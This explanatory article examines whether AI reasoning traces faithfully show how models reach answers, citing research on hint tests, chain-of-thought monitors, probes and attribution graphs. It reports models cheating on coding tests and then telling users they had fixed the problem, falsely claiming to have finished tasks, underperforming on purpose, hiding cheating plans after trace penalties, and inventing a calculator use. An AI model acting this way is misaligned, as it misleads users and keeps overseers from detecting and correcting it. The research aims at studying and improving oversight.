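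On this account, a hint slightly changes the odds at each point where the model could bring up a fact, doubt a step or go back. Suppose a sentence in favour of B has a 5 percent chance of appearing at each of 20 points without the hint, and a 10 percent chance with it. The hint then raises the chance of at least one such sentence from 64 to 88 percent. No single sentence is out of place, because the model might have written any of them without the hint.

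That makes nudged reasoning hard to spot. In informal tests, even frontier models often agreed with the flawed traces, although they could easily answer the same questions without them. The hinted traces contained fewer words like "wait" and "maybe", but a classifier using word frequencies could tell them from other traces with only 65 to 75 percent accuracy, which is not enough to judge a single trace. The account rests mainly on one small model, so it may not describe how larger ones work.

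If it is right, "faithful but incomplete" accurately describes many traces that don't mention the hint, though that is less reassuring than it sounds. Each step may have contributed to the answer, but the hint influenced which steps the model wrote, so the trace may include only those that support the hinted answer.

### How much an explanation has to include

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that faithfulness research can't compare a trace with how the model really reached its answer, because nobody knows how it did. Much of the research instead tests whether the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer. Models often fail this test, but people would too, because someone explaining a difficult decision leaves out many influences, including some they don't know about. We don't usually conclude that their explanation is worthless.

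The essay also points out that passing the test wouldn't prove much, because a model could depend entirely on its trace and still use it as a hidden code. Failing the test doesn't prove much either. A model that already knows the answer may write an accurate account of its reasons, even though its answer doesn't depend on having written it. The author later withdrew the essay's description of the work by Turpin and colleagues but kept the conclusions.

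The comparison with people is fair, but it doesn't excuse every omission. If a manager rejects a job applicant because of their name and writes a careful report about their lack of experience, the problem is that the report omits the real reason for the rejection, not that it fails to list everything that went on in the manager's brain.

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a faithful explanation must disclose all the relevant causes of a conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava later wrote their paper in reply to claims like this. But Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to match the internal computation item by item, so pointing out that prose must compress the computation doesn't refute them. They worry about uses such as medicine, where a plausible rationale could hide that a diagnosis relied on a spurious correlation.

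They also describe traces in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds up the sides using 13 without ever correcting the mistake. The model can't have used the step that gives 16 in the way the trace shows, and omission alone doesn't explain this.

The two camps mostly agree about what models do, but they disagree about which causes are relevant. That depends on the reader's purpose. To check whether B is correct, a reader can evaluate the argument for B and ignore the professor. But a reader who wants to know whether the model would have answered differently for a user who didn't know a famous professor needs the sentence that the trace left out.

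### What a mention and a silence are worth

The mention rate also determines how much a reader can infer when a trace doesn't mention a cue. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, which is within the range that Young measured. Suppose also that the trace acknowledges the cue 25 percent of the time when the model used it, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 1 percent of the time when it didn't.

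Out of 1,000 such traces, the model used the cue in 300 and acknowledged it in 75 of those. It didn't use the cue in the other 700, but 7 of them seem to acknowledge it anyway. So 82 traces contain an acknowledgement, and the cue influenced the answer in 75 of them, or 91 percent. The other 918 contain no acknowledgement, but the model used the cue in 225 of them, or 25 percent.

An acknowledgement therefore raises the estimated chance that the colleague's opinion mattered from 30 to 91 percent. A user who finds no mention of the colleague learns almost nothing, because the estimate falls only to 25 percent.

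The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Chance the cue was used, before reading | Mention rate if used | Mention rate if not used | Chance after a mention | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 1% | 91% | 25% |
| 30% | 75% | 1% | 97% | 10% |
| 30% | 2% | 1% | 46% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 29% |
| 80% | 25% | 1% | 99% | 75% |

If a model mentions the hints it uses 75 percent of the time, about the rate Young found for R1, then a trace that doesn't mention a hint is useful evidence that the model didn't use it. The same omission is almost no evidence when the rate is 2 percent, which is closer to what Cornish and Rogers found for helpful hints.

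The 1 percent rate for false acknowledgements is the weakest assumption. It is reasonable if only statements like "the professor says B, so I'll go with B" count as acknowledgements. If any appearance of the word "professor" counts, the rate could easily be 20 percent or more, because models often mention an opinion and then ignore or reject it. At 20 percent, a mention raises the estimate only from 30 to 35 percent. A reader should therefore look for a sentence that uses the cue as a reason for the answer.

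The first column also needs thought. If the user has written "please confirm that the clause is enforceable", the chance that the request influenced the answer may be well over 30 percent before anyone reads the trace. It would then still be high after reading a trace that doesn't mention the request.

Silence is even weaker evidence when the reader sees only a summary of the trace. If the summariser drops half of the acknowledgements, a mention rate of 25 percent falls to 12.5 percent, and silence lowers the estimate only to 27 percent. GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces may well have a different mention rate from any model in these tests.

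If a model is asked the same question 16 times and no trace mentions a cue, the 16 traces may be little better than one as evidence that the model didn't use it. The flat scores for metadata hints show that some models leave out the same thing every time. If each trace instead had an independent 25 percent chance of mentioning a cue the model had used, at least one of the 16 would mention it 99 percent of the time, so the absence of any mention would be strong evidence that the model hadn't used it.

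### What monitors learn from traces

Hint tests concern a cue that a model can follow without any reasoning. Traces are more informative about behaviour that requires some reasoning, such as cheating on a programming task. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 Thinking, used as a monitor, could detect this kind of behaviour from another model's trace.

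They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 tasks. If the monitor flags 32 of those 40 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 160, its score is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets zero. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 80 percent of the time.

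Hint tests need an adjustment because some models would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. If a model picks option D 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71 percent of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor gets a full detection score if it flags at least 71 percent of those answers.

Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI says traces gave monitors an advantage in almost every setting it studied.

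One of the tests gives a model a programming task that is impossible to do honestly, so if the code passes the checks, the model must have cheated. In one case, the model considered tampering with the clock that timed its program and wrote in its trace that this was "arguably cheating". In another, a model tampered with the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix, but its trace contained no sign of bad intent. A monitor has a good chance of catching the first model from its trace, but needs the code to catch the second.

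In tests where a model's tools were broken, some models told the user they had finished the task, and Guan and colleagues found that a monitor couldn't detect the lie from some of the traces. Lying about having finished takes no planning, so the model had no need to write anything down. Monitors also scored very low on Scruples, a test in which models judge who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes and tend to side with the user. Young's models likewise acknowledged the professor and their own earlier answers less often than they acknowledged stolen answer keys. A trace is therefore likely to be a poor guide to flattery.

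A monitor can do well without a complete trace. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication, where anyone who knows the fact can still follow the working. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure, and care about faithfulness only where its absence prevents a monitor from detecting something. That standard is sensible for catching misconduct, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why a model gave a particular piece of advice, unless someone has built a test to detect that reason.

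The scores can also mislead. In one test, models could deliberately give wrong answers to avoid appearing too capable, and the monitor's score seemed to fall late in training. OpenAI found that the model had largely stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the monitor was losing points for failing to find a motive behind ordinary mistakes. OpenAI now uses one part of its samples to decide whether an effect is real and another to calculate the score.

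Follow-up questions can bring out some of what a trace omits. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" and gave the monitor the trace each model wrote before replying. This improved the monitor's scores, particularly for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less. Someone with an open-weight model can do the same, and should read the new trace before the new answer.

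### What happens when training penalises the text

These inferences depend on models having little incentive to leave things out of their traces, and developers can create such an incentive by accident or on purpose.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported using an older model, GPT-4o, to read the traces of the company's most advanced model at the time. GPT-4o was very effective at detecting when the stronger model was cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising the model whenever its trace contained a plan to cheat failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

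A penalty based only on the trace's wording lowers the probability of traces that mention cheating, but it doesn't favor honesty over hidden cheating. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the second option keeps the reward for passing the tests.

Companies have since applied this kind of pressure by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that the programs scoring its models could see the reasoning text in 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for this and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found it had made the same mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

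OpenAI argued that the damage was probably slight. Graders that could see the traces gave similar rewards to those that couldn't, and the monitorability score changed little during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same score.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer thinks the evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the news had caused. The rest comes from effects that the score might miss. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so that would be 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model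 might learn to stop writing such things while its trace otherwise stayed normal.

The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent. If it happened, the traces could still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it, so monitoring for misconduct might work as before. But researchers would lose the sentences they most want to see, which give early evidence that the model has bad goals at all. Outsiders also have to take much of OpenAI's evidence on trust, and the reviewer says it wouldn't convince anyone who assumed that the company was reporting selectively.

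Traces can leave out evidence even if the developer never grades them. According to the review, OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which may pass on a habit of leaving things out, and training on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, found another possible cause when they trained models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. In a run with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's choice of words, the model cheated with reasoning that didn't match what it did. In the run without the penalty, the model also cheated, but its reasoning was faithful. Plausibly, the original model was unlikely to write openly about cheating, so the penalty discouraged it. But with only two runs to compare, the difference could have another cause.

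Google has reported the clearest figures so far. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have seen only the fall and thought the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

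After the penalty, a trace that doesn't mention a shortcut is weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. If we again assume a 30 percent chance of a shortcut and a 1 percent rate of false mentions, the chance that the model took a shortcut when its trace mentions none would rise from 5 percent before the penalty to 14 percent after it.

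## Read pauses, length and changes of mind as the text streams

All the checks so far would work on a saved transcript, but someone watching the text stream can also see how fast it arrives and where it pauses. Pauses, long deliberation and changes of mind are useful signs in a person, because people usually pause to think. A language model's pauses have little to do with its answer, and researchers have compared several of the other cues with evidence from models' activations.

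### Speed and pauses

A model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token is "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum, and it can't pause between tokens to do more. So when a raw trace stalls for four seconds in the middle of a sentence, the cause is almost certainly outside the model.

The time a user waits for an answer is roughly

wait = queue + prompt processing + tokens written / tokens per second + tools + summariser

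A request may wait in a queue until a server is free. Processing the prompt takes longer for a 200-page contract than for a one-line question. The number of tokens per second depends on the hardware and on how many other requests share it. When a model calls a tool, such as a web search, it writes nothing until the result comes back, so a long pause may just mean that a website is slow. A summariser adds delay because it needs a stretch of raw text to work on. The screen may stay still while the first model writes hundreds of tokens, and then a whole sentence appears at once.

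Suppose an app displays "Thinking" for 60 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, with no other delays, the model wrote 3,000 tokens. If a busy server generated only 15 tokens per second, and a search took 20 of the 60 seconds, the model wrote 600. The user can't tell these cases apart from the elapsed time, but could from the provider's token count.

Speed does depend on the text under speculative decoding, a common technique. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so predictable text comes out faster. A sudden burst may mean that the model is restating the question or copying a formula, which is easy to predict even if the problem is hard.

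### Length and difficulty

Unlike waiting time, the token count measures the model's own output, but a higher count does not necessarily mean more effort. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* using mazes, whose difficulty they could calculate exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of every step that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it. A model that had learned the algorithm would write longer traces for mazes that take A* more steps.

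The model found a correct path in 80 percent of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and the length of its traces roughly matched the mazes' difficulty. The match was loose or absent on mazes generated in other ways. The model did worst on 100 grids with no walls, where it found a valid path in only five and sometimes kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation it needs.

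However, this model was trained only on mazes, and it learned by copying traces, not through reinforcement learning. It had no working method for empty grids, so the length of its traces there may be a poor guide to models that can solve the problems they get. In much larger models, length does rise with difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their average outputs ranged from 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and from 20,000 to 61,000 on puzzles that people find hard. Kimi K2 always wrote the most, but GPT-5 wrote the least and had the highest accuracy at every level. A longer trace from the same model therefore suggests a harder problem, but little can be inferred from comparing the lengths of two models' traces.

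Length is also a poor sign that the answer is right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 5.7 percent as the puzzles got harder and its traces longer. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found several competition problems on which R1's accuracy over repeated attempts rose with the length of the trace, peaked, and then fell. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the most useful length for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was about 1,000 tokens on the easiest MATH problems and 7,500 on the hardest. If a model is still writing about a simple sum after 6,000 tokens, the reader has some reason to check the result.

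Reasoning models often write far more than a problem requires. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on trivial problems they can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as a non-reasoning model, with little gain in accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore defines a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of a trace from which the model gives the correct answer. If a trace runs to 4,000 tokens but the model already answers correctly when made to stop after 300, the difficulty for that model is 300. Someone watching the text sees all 4,000 tokens and can't tell that the first 300 were enough.

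### How a probe finds an answer early

Researchers can look for that point in the activations. They collect activations from many traces, label each trace with the option the model finally chose, and train a probe to predict the label. They then test it on questions it hasn't seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the activations at one token and gives each option k a score:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

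where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. An attention probe first combines the activations from all the tokens so far:

h = Σ aₜ hₜ

The weights aₜ add up to 1, and the probe learns which tokens should get the most weight. It can therefore use information from a decisive sentence 2,000 tokens back.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes to look for performative reasoning, text that reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on an answer internally. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of MMLU questions, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

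For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe correctly predicted the model's final choice 88 percent of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. The best linear probe was right 32 percent of the time. An attention probe trained on randomly shuffled labels was right 28 percent of the time, close to chance, which is evidence that the probes were decoding the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions themselves.

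Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final choice at each point in the trace: the probe, forced answering (making the model answer from the text so far), and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same text and judged which option the model was leaning towards. They told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, but the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and compared the slopes at intervals of 5 percent:

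gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85 to 95 percent over the whole trace while the monitor's rises from 35 to 95, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.50. The text greatly improved the monitor's accuracy but added little to the probe's, which was already high at the start. If both accuracies rise from 40 to 80 percent, the gap is zero.

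| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's traces were thus much more performative on recall questions than on hard science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the science questions was about half its gap on recall.

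Because the measure compares slopes, it doesn't detect a constant lead. If a probe improves from 60 to 90 percent while the monitor improves from 20 to 50, the probe is 40 points ahead throughout, but the measured gap is zero. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the text and the activations became more informative at about the same rate, though the activations may still have held more information about the answer than the text did.

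The monitor's instructions also put it at a disadvantage early on. A person who knows the answer to a recall question can often guess what the model will choose before it writes anything, but the monitor wasn't allowed to guess. The early difference on MMLU-Redux therefore measures what is explicit in the text, which is less than a well-informed reader could predict.

One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Another question asked what the line "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3. The probe gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2, and that probability rose to 90 percent. At step 38 R1 wrote about the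 difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed. So what the model writes next can still affect its answer, even after a confident reading.

Experiments on maths also suggest that some answers form during the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen models by giving them longer and longer parts of correct solutions to school maths problems. Of the problems the models could answer with the whole solution, they got less than 5 percent right when given only the first step. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that, in nearly all the models and training runs tested, the probability of a model's final answer rose as the model received more of its own trace.

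### Model size and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models distilled from it. On MMLU-Redux, the probes could generally decode the answer earlier in larger models. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results to one another.

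A larger model has probably memorised more of the facts in these questions, so it needs to work out less. But the smaller models also had different training, and probes can fail for technical reasons. Many of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model couldn't decode the answer, depending on the layer. The trend fits the idea that questions that are easy for a model lead to more performative text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

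If a probe can detect that the answer has settled, a developer can end the reasoning there and save money. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95 percent confidence kept 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68 percent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 percent also kept 97 percent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even on these hard questions, much of the text came after the answer was mostly settled. The abstract gives savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, presumably for different thresholds.

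### What a reversal is worth

"Wait" and "let me reconsider" seem to be the clearest signs that a model is changing its mind. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark three kinds of reversal in R1's MMLU-Redux traces: corrections of earlier steps, sudden realisations, and doubts about earlier reasoning. They then separated out the 215 of 522 traces (41 percent) in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout.

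The confident traces contained 0.020 reversals per step (one paragraph), and the others 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Reversals were thus about twice as common in the less confident traces, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of internal confidence. The less confident traces also include any in which the probe was unsure throughout, without a large shift.

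A reader can work out roughly what one reversal in an R1 trace is worth. Before reading, the chance that the model was confident throughout is 41 percent. After a reversal at some step, it is

0.41 × 0.020 / (0.41 × 0.020 + 0.59 × 0.045) = 0.24

or 24 percent. If 30 steps go by without a reversal, and each step is independent of the others, the chance rises to about 60 percent. Both are real changes, but neither is large enough to settle the matter for one trace.

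The evidence that reversals coincide with shifts in the model's internal answer is even weaker. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of at least 20 percent in the probability of the leading answer and checked whether a reversal followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, doubts about earlier reasoning were twice as common after such a shift as in other stretches of text, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reversals sometimes seemed to come before the shift. The results also depended substantially on how many steps and how large a shift counted, so a reader can't use "wait" to tell when the model changed its mind.

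Models sometimes express doubt after their answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open-weight models to answer after every sentence of their traces. They used only traces in which the reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence and the model couldn't answer correctly without it. The final answer usually became dominant from one sentence to the next, at a point they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

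The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Sentences after the boundary often began with hedging words and rechecked the result, but the answer hardly ever changed. When the researchers changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95 percent of the time. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20 percent of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61 percent of the time.

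The two edits aren't quite equivalent, because the first left the decisive part of the trace intact. When the researchers changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28 percent of cases, so the model still used some of the later text, though most of the time that text seems to have been unnecessary.

Reversals before the boundary were more meaningful. Models sometimes became confident in one answer and then replaced it with another. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens compared with 306). The text after "wait" can therefore help a reader judge whether the reasoning was still affecting the answer. It probably was if the model replaces 36 with 42, but if the model checks 42 and gets 42 again, the answer may have been fixed long before. The check may still be useful, because a reader can see whether the arithmetic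 is correct.

### When the answer first appears

The first appearance of the final answer in a trace doesn't show when the model reached that answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of questions. At each step, they checked whether the model's activations gave the correct answer a probability above 30 percent and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed in 61.9 percent of steps on average, ranging from 4 to 92 percent depending on the model and the questions.

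Li and colleagues classify 58 percent of the mismatches as continued writing after the model had settled on its answer. That category includes any mismatch in which the internal reading barely changed, and 30 percent is a low threshold for calling an answer settled. An answer can also appear in the text just because the model is listing the options. The study is good evidence that an answer's first appearance in the text is an unreliable sign of when the model settled on it, but weaker evidence about how much of the text is performative.

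A probe can have a similar problem with options that the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe could identify that candidate from the model's activations 97 percent of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to find the final answer, did little better than guessing, with 22 percent accuracy compared with 19 percent for chance.

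On MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, by contrast, a probe could read the final answer more easily than the option the model would mention next, even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the questions and the type of probe together, so they can't say which of these made the difference. Their result doesn't refute the finding about R1's recall questions, but it means that a successful probe isn't enough to prove that the model has decided.

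A reader without a probe can use the first statement of the final answer as the latest point by which the model became able to produce it. If "so it's B" first appears halfway through a raw trace and the final answer is B, the model could produce B by then, and perhaps much earlier. But in a line like "B: this would require a higher temperature", the model may only be going through the answer options.

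### Decisions to act

Two studies of when models decide to act reached nearly opposite results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), by Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, examined when a model decides whether to call a tool. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this decision from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 on both sets of tasks for both models. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes became less accurate early in the trace and then recovered, and their predictions at the start and end agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

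The researchers also tried to change whether the model called a tool. They took the average activations for cases with a tool call, subtracted the average for cases without one, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model worked. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available to the model was one for setting the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With the added activations, it reasoned that it should use the tool, and set the volume to 100.

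This shows that the direction they found in the activations can affect both the action and the reasons given for it. But they applied the change throughout the prompt and the trace, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the first token alone determined the decision.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied whether an assistant following a group conversation should speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began its trace, a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation got 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 after a quarter, half and three quarters of the trace, and 0.976 at the end.

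Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The prompt lists the available tools, so it is often clear from the start whether one fits the request. Deciding whether a conversation needs a correction may take more work. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found the same contrast across 12 kinds of question. On knowledge questions, a probe could often detect the answer near the start. When a model had to work out whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50 percent until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97 percent. The early signals on easier questions were also less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe these signals as a rough impression of the answer, not a finished plan.

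If requests that need a tool are worded differently from those that don't, a classifier could score well from the words alone. Esakkiraja and colleagues' high early scores may partly reflect such differences in wording, since their main results don't include a comparison with a text-only classifier like the one Mendi and Bent used.

Mendi and Bent's probe may have missed an early decision. It read one token at a time, and in Boppana and colleagues' tests, probes of that kind could hardly read R1's answers even when attention probes could. The high score of Mendi and Bent's probe at the end may also come partly from the conclusion the model had just written. They tested only 196 cases at these points. In full rather than shortened conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond the text.

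Training can also change when a decision forms. When Mendi and Bent trained the same Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. So a finding about when one model decides may not hold for a version trained differently.

### A guide to the live cues

The table assumes that the reader has no access to the activations. The inferences from summaries are weaker because another model wrote them.

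| Cue | Supported, raw trace | Supported, summary | Unsupported in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause | A server, network or tool probably caused a delay | The same, or the summariser is waiting for more text | The model has reached a hard step |
| A burst of fast text | The words may have been easy to predict | The summariser has produced its next piece | The problem is easy |
| Long reasoning | The problem is probably harder for this model than one with a shorter trace | The same, if judged by the billed tokens | The answer is more likely to be right |
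| Hedging | The answer may have been unsettled at some point | Almost nothing | The model's level of confidence |
| "Wait", then the same answer | The model is somewhat less likely to have been confident throughout | The trace probably included a check | The check affected the answer |
| One stated answer replaces another | The reasoning was probably still affecting the answer | The trace probably included a change of answer | The exact moment when the model changed its answer |
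| The final answer first appears | The model could produce it by this point | The model could produce it by some point in the trace so far | The model decided at this moment |
| No reversals on a recall question | The model may have had the answer from the start | Almost nothing | The written reasons produced the answer |

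## Check the text against the model's activations

Anyone with access to a model's activations can look for things that its text leaves out. A probe checks for one thing at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Attribution graphs trace the internal steps that led to an output, and natural language autoencoders translate activations into sentences. Both can reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

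### How an attribution graph works

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because many have several seemingly unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for them, made up of 30 million "features". Only a small share are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers run a prompt through the model and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They delete the features that contributed little, then group and label the rest by hand.

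Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, a word that appears nowhere in the text. The Texas features then combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

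The substitute only approximates the original model, so a graph is a hypothesis that needs testing. The researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

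To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 should be active for 100 of these sums. On a plot with one number on each axis, these sums are spaced ten apart in each direction, which makes the pattern easy to recognise.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. As the model's explanation implies, 6 and 9 matter together, but the graph shows no 1 being carried to the tens.

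Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Its method for adding came from whatever weight changes made the right numbers more probable, and nothing forced that method to match the explanations.

In this example, the model described its method after it had answered, when someone asked. This is good evidence that a model can describe a method it didn't use. It is much weaker evidence about working that comes before an answer, so it doesn't prove that reasoning traces are false, as people often claim. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, those words would have been in the cache when it produced the final digits, and it could have used them.

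The same last-digit features are also active where a reader wouldn't expect addition. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

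### Steps that match, steps made up, steps worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three short pieces of written reasoning. In the first, one step of the problem was to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal one.

The other two needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one case, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. The researchers can't rule out that it did some work they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

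In the last case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it worked backward from the user's 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked this step might mistake the 0.8 for ordinary rounding.

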